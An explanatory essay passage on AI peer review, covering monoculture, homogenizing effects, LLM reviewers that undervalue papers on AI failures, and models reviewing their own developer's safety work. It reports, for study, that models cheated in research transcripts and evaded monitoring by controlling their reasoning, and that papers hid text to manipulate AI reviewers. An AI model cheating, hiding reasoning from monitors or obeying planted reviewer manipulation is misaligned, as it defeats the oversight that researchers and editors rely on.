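Hedden and Raghavan also point out that people make correlated errors because they share a culture and information. A monoculture can be better than many separate algorithms if its one algorithm combines the judgments of all of them. In their hiring simulations, the combined system chose the best candidates, separate algorithms came a close second, and a single ordinary algorithm did worst. For journals, this would mean pooling several different models rather than running one model several times. It would cost more,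 and the gain would shrink if the models had learned the same mistakes.

They find two objections more convincing. A single algorithm uses less information than many independent ones, and it may never select candidates whose quality is uncertain. The second objection is the selective labels problem across a whole field. Sending a random share of rejected papers to reviewers would help here too.

Venues could form a monoculture without anyone intending it. Hedden and Raghavan describe a model from *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), by Kleinberg and Raghavan, in which two employers can each use their own algorithm or a more accurate shared one. Each does better by switching, whatever the other does, but in some cases they hire worse candidates overall when both switch, because they lose the benefit of a second opinion. The loss in this model is modest. Editors comparing review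 tools would have the same incentive, since each journal would reasonably want the most accurate one.

### The homogenization loop

If AI reviewers reward a certain kind of paper, the effect could build on itself. This would be separate from the growth in submissions seen at Organization Science, though AI could drive both. The homogenization loop has four links, and the evidence for them is uneven:

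1. AI reviewers give higher scores to papers in a certain style. Baumann and colleagues measured this in their rewriting test, although invented content may account for part of the gain.
2. Authors adapt their papers to AI reviewers. The evidence here is partial. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (2026), a worldwide randomized experiment, authors who received AI feedback submitted more revised versions within a month than those who didn't. So authors do respond, but the result doesn't show that their papers became more alike. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites evidence that texts with more signs of LLM use are less distinctive, but that could happen without any authors trying to please an AI reviewer.
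3. Venues accept the adapted papers, and the published record narrows. This is conjecture. AI scores would have to influence a large share of decisions, and at ICLR people still make them. The higher acceptance rate of papers with an AI-assisted review at ICLR 2024 suggests that some influence is possible.
4. Developers train new models on the narrower record, and these models judge papers more uniformly. One small experiment measured this for reviews. Whether it happens in commercial models is unknown.

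Changes in what reviewers ask for could also make papers more alike. Gusev found that complaints about clarity fell from 24% of criticisms at ICLR in 2020–2022 to 10% in 2027. Requests for broader experiments rose from 13% to 18%, and requests for more statistical rigour from 2% to 7%. Authors who comply will add similar experiments and tests. This would improve many papers, but might not improve a short theoretical one. Nobody has shown that LLMs caused the shift.

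### Training a reviewer on AI reviews

Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment on training data in *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, on ICLR reviews from 2018 to 2023, then used it to review papers from ICLR 2024. They trained copies of this model further on 2024 reviews, varying only the mix of conference reviews and model-written ones. Each copy reviewed the same 2,000 papers three times.

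| Share of AI-written reviews in the further training | 0% | 33% | 66% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance between reviews of one paper | 0.159 | 0.153 | 0.147 | 0.142 |
| Spread of reviews across different papers | 0.609 | 0.584 | 0.580 | 0.579 |

Training only on AI reviews made a model's reviews of the same paper 11% less varied and its reviews of different papers 5% less varied. Most of the 5% drop appeared once a third of the training reviews came from AI.

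Ratings also bunched together. The share of reviews giving a 6, just above ICLR's acceptance threshold, rose from 33.4% to 40.0%, while the share giving a 3 fell from 20.1% to 11.2%. Papers with low official ratings increasingly got a 5 or 6. A journal that used such a model for triage would find it harder to pick out weak papers, the one task for which a score like AIPR's works fairly well.

The narrowing seems to be reversible, provided that developers can still find enough reviews written by people. In a second round of training, models that had earlier learned from AI reviews were trained only on the conference's own reviews. They then wrote reviews about as varied as those from models that had never learned from AI reviews. The narrowing got worse only when the new training data contained AI reviews again.

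That could become difficult at ICLR, which publishes its reviews without marking which ones came from an LLM. The "official" ICLR reviews in the experiment may already have included some LLM-written ones. Commercial developers, however, train much larger models on far more varied data and can filter out unwanted text. Two rounds with one small model are too little to predict what will happen to those systems.

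### Would unconventional research suffer?

Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Are we still able to recognize pearls?*, argue that AI reviewers will favour standard research and penalize ideas that break with established patterns, and that researchers would then learn to write for the algorithm instead of pursuing discoveries. This is plausible because models learn from past papers and reviews, and an unusual paper resembles few of them. Văduva and colleagues test ways to detect AI-written reviews, but they don't test this prediction.

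Human reviewers are conservative too. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* cites a 2016 study that randomly assigned research proposals to evaluators and found that scores depended systematically on how novel a proposal was and how far it lay from the evaluator's expertise. Reiter's worry about interdisciplinary papers also concerned human editors. An AI reviewer could be biased against unusual research and still be no worse than the people it replaces.

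Baumann and colleagues answer that human biases differ from one reviewer to the next and partly cancel out, while a model repeats its bias on every paper. In the four-venue example, an unusual paper with a 30% chance of acceptance at each venue would have a 76% chance of getting in somewhere if the venues judged independently, but only 30% if they shared a model. This argument is weaker where human reviewers share a prejudice, for instance against a method that a whole field considers discredited, because trying more venues then doesn't help much either.

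A shared bias may at least be easier to find and correct. Hedden and Raghavan note that discrimination by a single algorithm can be easier to detect than discrimination that emerges from many separate decisions. A journal can test a model on thousands of papers, far more than it could ask reviewers to read, and then adjust the model or stop using it. But the journal would first have to know which unusual papers deserve better scores, and the people who judge that may share the model's bias.

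Nobody seems to have tested directly whether AI reviewers are harder on unconventional work than human reviewers. In a fair test, experts would rate how far new submissions depart from their field's usual methods and questions. Researchers could then take papers that independent checks found equally sound and compare how much human and AI scores drop for the more unusual ones.

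## Papers about risks and failures: AI as a judge of AI safety research

*LLM-REVAL* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) simulated a conference at which LLMs wrote half the papers and reviewed all of them. The reviewer model favored LLM-written papers over human ones. It also kept rejecting a few human papers about the risks, biases and limitations of AI, even after several rounds of revision. If models do this in general, AI safety research could suffer, because much of it investigates how AI systems fail. The simulation didn't test that effect directly.

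### A simulated conference

Li and colleagues took 100 human-written papers submitted to ICLR, ten on each of ten machine-learning topics. ICLR had accepted 41 of them. For each one, two DeepSeek models wrote a new paper from the same keywords. The simulation then worked as follows:

1. Three simulated reviewers score a paper from 1 to 10, read a simulated reply from its author and score it again. A simulated area chair adds a seventh score.
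2. The paper is accepted if the seven scores average at least 6.
3. An LLM revises each rejected paper in response to the reviews and resubmits it. The process stops after six rounds.

One model plays all the reviewing roles. To choose it, the researchers tested three candidates on 100 other ICLR decisions, half of them acceptances. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 predicted 80% of the decisions correctly, and its scores correlated with the human scores at 0.53. Gemini 3.1 Pro did about as well (78% and 0.59), and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worse (66% and 0.40).

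This test was easier than real reviewing because it left out borderline papers. The rejected papers had official scores of 1 to 4, and the accepted ones had scores of 6 to 9. In the simulation, most of the effects occurred near the cut-off of 6.

### Higher scores for experiments that never happened

The table shows the results of the first round.

| | Human-written papers | LLM-written papers |
|---|---|---|
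| Average score | 5.94 | 6.21 |
| Accepted | 49% | 78% |
| Higher score within a matched pair | 26% | 66% |

The gap in average scores is small, but it made a large difference to acceptances because many papers scored close to 6. The researchers report that the other reviewer models showed the same pattern.

The LLM-written papers had no real results. Running the experiments would have been slow and expensive, so the software predicted the results instead. Li and colleagues capped each predicted improvement at the size of the improvement in the matched human paper, so that the LLM-written papers couldn't win just by claiming better numbers. But invented results can still be tidier than real ones. The two papers in each pair also shared only a topic, so their ideas could differ in quality.

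This caveat makes the result a weaker measure of bias but raises more concern about using the reviewer model as a filter. The model accepted 78 papers reporting experiments that never took place, though a person who read only the text might have made the same mistake.

To test whether people shared the model's preference, the researchers took the 15 pairs in which it had most favoured the LLM-written paper. Two annotators compared each pair without knowing who or what had written each paper. They chose the human-written paper in 17 of 30 judgments (57%) and the LLM-written one in 10 (33%). That lead could be chance, but the result is hard to reconcile with people sharing the model's strong preference. Picking the pairs with the largest gaps also picks the model's worst mistakes, so the check doesn't show which papers people would have preferred across all 100 pairs. Three of the 13 annotators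 were co-authors of the study.

Style seems to explain part of the model's preference. When an LLM polished 40% of the text of human papers without changing the content, the papers' average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. Baumann and colleagues found a larger gain when LLMs rewrote papers, but those rewrites sometimes added invented content.

### Real reviews show less favouritism

Evidence from actual conferences suggests the opposite. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) analysed more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. At ICLR in 2024 and 2025, reviews written with an LLM's help scored human-written papers 0.25 points higher than other reviews did, and LLM-assisted papers 0.63 points higher.

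LLM-assisted reviews were more generous to weak papers of every kind, and LLM-assisted papers were more often weak. This made the reviews seem to favour LLM-assisted papers, but the effect disappeared once the researchers took the quality of the papers into account.

The two studies don't quite contradict each other. Most of the reviews that Sharma and colleagues examined involved a person, and the papers were real research that an LLM had helped to write, whereas in the simulation LLMs did everything. Sharma and colleagues also generated reviews entirely by LLM and found that these gave good and bad papers similar ratings. That can narrow the gap between a weak paper and a better one, but it can't put the weak one ahead. So if the human papers in the simulation really were better, generosity toward weak papers wouldn't be enough to explain why the human papers scored lower.

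The evidence for a preference for LLM-written papers is currently fairly strong when a model reviews alone, but weak when a person uses a model to help write a review.

### The papers that never passed

Revision helped most papers. After one revision, the average score rose from 5.66 to 6.02 for rejected human-written papers and from 5.79 to 6.09 for rejected LLM-written papers. Some of this was real improvement. For LLM-written papers, annotators looked at 174 criticisms that a change to the text could address and found that the revision had improved matters for 81 of them. By the third round, the reviewer model had accepted every LLM-written paper.

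After six rounds, the LLM reviewer was still rejecting 5% of the human-written papers. Li and colleagues found that the low-scoring human-written papers were disproportionately about biases, risks, adversarial attacks and limitations. They conclude that LLM reviewers persistently undervalue such work, although human experts consider it valuable.

There is only modest evidence that experts valued these five papers. ICLR's reviewers gave them about 5 out of 10, and the conference accepted one. In the whole sample, rejected papers averaged 4.7 and accepted ones 6.5. The model's first verdict matched ICLR's for most of the five. After revision, the model accepted other middling papers but not these, and five papers are too few to explain why.

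Li and colleagues also counted negative words, such as "risk", "bias" and "failure", in the abstracts of the human papers, and found that scores fell as the number of such words rose. This analysis covers many more papers than the five that never passed, but it doesn't control for the quality of the papers. If papers about limitations were weaker on average, an unbiased reviewer would give them lower scores too.

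### Why would a model mark such papers down?

The model may treat a paper's subject as a fault in the paper. A reviewer has to list weaknesses, and an abstract about bias and failure uses many of the same words that describe weaknesses. This explanation is consistent with the evidence Howell and colleagues cite that LLMs penalize authors for disclosing limitations.

The simulation supports it only in part, because among LLM-written papers, scores rose with the number of negative words. The LLM-written abstracts stayed positive in tone however many such words they contained, so the framing may matter more than the subject. (The list of negative words is also crude. It includes "gap", "sparsity" and "challenging", which turn up in all sorts of papers.)

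Another possibility is that the model penalizes papers that describe a problem without offering a solution. Li and colleagues published simulated reviews of a paper on whether LLMs make unfair predictions from tables of data. The paper's average score was 5.14, and by the end of the discussion all three reviewers criticized it for offering no new way to reduce the bias. That would be a fair criticism if the paper had promised a remedy, but it is an odd one when the aim was to measure a problem. Revising the text can't address it, because a remedy would take new research. This could explain why a few papers stayed stuck for six rounds, though a single published example is weak evidence.

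A more general difference in taste could also be responsible. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) reports that human reviewers emphasize novelty and clarity, while LLMs emphasize empirical rigour and technical detail. The first report of an unexpected failure may be new and important but rest on one model and a few examples.

An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would give a model three versions of each finished study of failures: the original, one with the same findings in neutral language, and one with a routine remedy added at the end. If the neutral wording raised the score, the model would be penalizing the vocabulary. If only the remedy raised it, the model would be judging studies of failures by the standards of method papers.

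### From the simulation to safety research

The worry about AI safety research depends on three premises:

1. *Much safety research reports failures.* This is plainly true of audits, tests for deception and studies of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training). None of the studies here measures what share of the field such work makes up, and many safety papers propose a method instead.
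2. *Models mark such work down.* The simulation gives this some support. But its ten topics, which included evaluation and hallucination, didn't include safety as a field of its own. The evidence also comes down to five papers that never passed and a link between negative words and low scores that may partly reflect quality.
3. *Models increasingly screen safety research.* Models certainly read more of it than they used to, because they read more of everything. Biswas and colleagues ran their system on every paper in AAAI-26's main track, so any safety papers there got an AI review too. But those reviews had no score, and few venues let a model reject a paper.

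So the argument depends most on the premise about how models score failure reports, which has the weakest support. The premise about screening is only partly true, since models already read submissions but mostly do not yet reject them. Researchers could easily test the scoring directly, because ICLR publishes reviews of both accepted and rejected papers. They could sort its safety submissions into those that report failures and those that propose remedies, then check whether the gap between AI and human scores differs between the two groups.

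### Where models already judge safety work

Some venues for safety research plan to use AI. The forthcoming Alignment journal, which will publish research on making AI systems do what people intend, is developing software to find problems in manuscripts before they go to reviewers. At first, only the editor would see the results. If the software proved accurate, it could later return flagged papers automatically to their authors, who could resubmit after considering the criticism and fixing any real problems.

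The plan covers mistakes that an editor can check by reading a paragraph or two, such as making a mathematical error or ignoring a standard counterargument. This should protect reports of failures fairly well, because failing to offer a solution isn't that kind of mistake. The journal also expects to commission AI reviews, which human reviewers would see only after submitting their own. Jess Riedel, who is helping to set up the journal, expects editors to desk-reject weak submissions by hand in the short term.

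Mirror, a journal of AI interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), describes itself as fully automated and publishes research on LLMs that LLMs conducted and wrote up. Documented cases of research forums or funders letting a model judge the merit of safety work are hard to find.

The best-documented uses are inside Anthropic. In one project, Anthropic had Claude look for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in other models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). It graded each method mainly by a number:

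share of safety gap closed = (score after − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

On deception, Claude's methods closed an average of 85% of the gap between a model's score before training and a perfect score, which would raise a score of 60 out of 100 to 94. The figure for six experienced researchers was 20%, but they couldn't test and refine their proposals as Claude could. Anthropic also tried the best methods on tests that Claude hadn't seen and on larger models.

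AI also did some of the judging. To enforce the project's rules, a monitoring agent read every method before it was run. Claude Opus 4.8 then searched about 1,600 transcripts of the research for cheating and found attempts in 39 of them.

A numerical score does not depend on a reviewer's taste, but it can mislead in other ways. In an earlier experiment, Anthropic had Claude work on using a weak model to train a stronger one. Claude recovered 97% of the performance gap between the two models, compared with 23% for two human researchers. The Decoder reported that the gains disappeared in production. The later project had more success on this point. Claude Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the safety gap in an early version of Opus 4.8, close to the 72% closed by the released model.

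This kind of grading also favors remedies over the discovery of new failures, because a remedy can be scored by how much it improves a benchmark result, while a new failure has no benchmark yet. Anthropic acknowledges that some failures are too rare or too recent for any benchmark to exist. A laboratory that chose its research by such scores could neglect the search for new problems, even if its AI reviewers had no bias against bad news.

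### When the judge is also the subject

Anthropic has also used Claude to review its assessments of Claude models. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.7, it asked another of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, to review a near-final draft of the report on the new model's alignment. According to longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, Mythos Preview wrote that the assessment was done under time pressure, that it was still unclear whether the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, and that there was less evidence from internal use than for some earlier releases. Anthropic broadly agreed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also has a section headed "Claude's review of this assessment".

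Claude has also helped investigate its own incidents. In four cybersecurity tests, it had been told it was in a simulation but was connected to the open internet. To look for similar cases, Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that a simpler scan had flagged. Claude found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

Peer review normally deals with conflicts of interest by hiding the authors' names or choosing a reviewer who has no connection with them. Neither works well when the reviewer is a model and the paper is about that model. Hiding the authors' names doesn't help, because a paper reporting that a model deceives its users has to name the model. Using a different model often means using a competitor's, which could be biased in the opposite direction. This problem is separate from the favouritism toward famous authors because it comes from the paper's subject.

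A conflict of interest can matter even if the model has no motive. Its developer chose its training, which may have affected how it describes the company's products. The model may also share the flaw it is supposed to detect. A model that flatters people may not flag flattery in a transcript, just as reviewers built on similar models can make the same errors. Deliberate concealment is the most alarming possibility, but Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no long-term strategic deception or evasion of oversight.

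Direct evidence of bias is limited and, for recent models, mildly reassuring. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test of whether Claude models rate a transcript more favourably when told that Claude wrote it. The small model Haiku 4.5 clearly did, while the effect was less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and Sonnet 4.6 fell in between. Mythos Preview's criticisms of the Opus 4.7 report show that a model can find fault with its developer's work, though Anthropic already accepted most of those criticisms.

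These are the developer's own tests, and none of them concerns research papers. A better test would follow the economics experiment that swapped authors' names. Researchers would take papers that report a failure in one company's model, change only the model's name, and have several companies' models review every version. If Claude scored papers about Claude's failures lower, or GPT models did the same for papers about GPT's, the difference in scores would show that the conflict is real and how large it is.

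Checking AI judges may also get harder. Anthropic trusts its search for cheating partly because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal attempts to cheat in its written reasoning, but warns that future models may not. The card for Mythos 5.1 says the model is among the most capable tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning and at completing side tasks undetected, which Anthropic takes as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

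### Agents4Science: AI authors and AI reviewers

Agents4Science, an online conference held in October 2025, used AI systems as both authors and reviewers. In *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025) describe how they ran it. Every paper had to have an AI system as its first author, and people could be co-authors. About two thirds of the papers were about AI itself, and evaluating AI systems was one of the most common themes.

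The conference received 315 submissions and desk-rejected 62 as incomplete. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each scored the other 253 from 1 to 6. Papers that averaged at least 4 went to a human expert, who didn't see the AI reviews. The organizers then used both kinds of review to choose the papers:

| Stage | Papers |
|---|---|
| Scored by three LLMs | 253 |
| Rejected on the LLMs' scores alone | 174 |
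| Read by a human expert | 79 |
| Accepted | 48 |

Unlike the AAAI pilot, this was true AI triage, because 69% of complete papers were rejected before any human expert reviewed them. The organizers had adjusted the AI reviewers' instructions in advance to make their scores match human scores for past ICLR papers as closely as possible.

The three models still disagreed a good deal. GPT-5's scores averaged 2.3, Claude's 3.0 and Gemini's 4.2, and the average correlation between two models was 0.48. On the 79 papers that people also scored, GPT-5 differed from the human score by an average of 0.91 points, Claude by 1.09 and Gemini by 2.73, which is more than half the length of the scale. These papers reached human reviewers because their AI scores were high, so the comparison probably exaggerates how generously all three models scored.

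The human experts judged some papers very differently than the models did. Gemini called one paper "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that its authors had either not finished the experiments or reported only the favourable results. If the reviewer was right, this kind of mistake would be dangerous in a filter for safety research, because a paper that wrongly claims a model has been made safe could do more harm than a dull one. The AI reviewers did catch some real errors, including a paper that named two different biomarkers as its main finding and another that gave different values for the same statistic in its text and table.

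People also found some of the research technically correct but uncreative. Papers that AI had produced almost entirely, from hypothesis to manuscript, made up 23% of submissions but only 15% of accepted papers. This suggests that human involvement improved the work, but authors reported their own use of AI, and careful authors may simply have been more involved.

The organizers' software searched the web for every reference, and 56% of the papers had at least one that it could not find. Some of these may have been false alarms, like those from ICLR's similar system. Two papers contained text meant to manipulate the AI reviewers, and the conference accepted neither.

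All of the human reviewers' corrections concerned papers that the models had passed. The conference didn't ask experts to review the 174 papers that the models rejected, so its results don't show how many of those were good, or whether the good ones included papers reporting failures. Bianchi and colleagues have published all the submissions and reviews, so other researchers could still find out by having experts review a random sample of the rejected papers.
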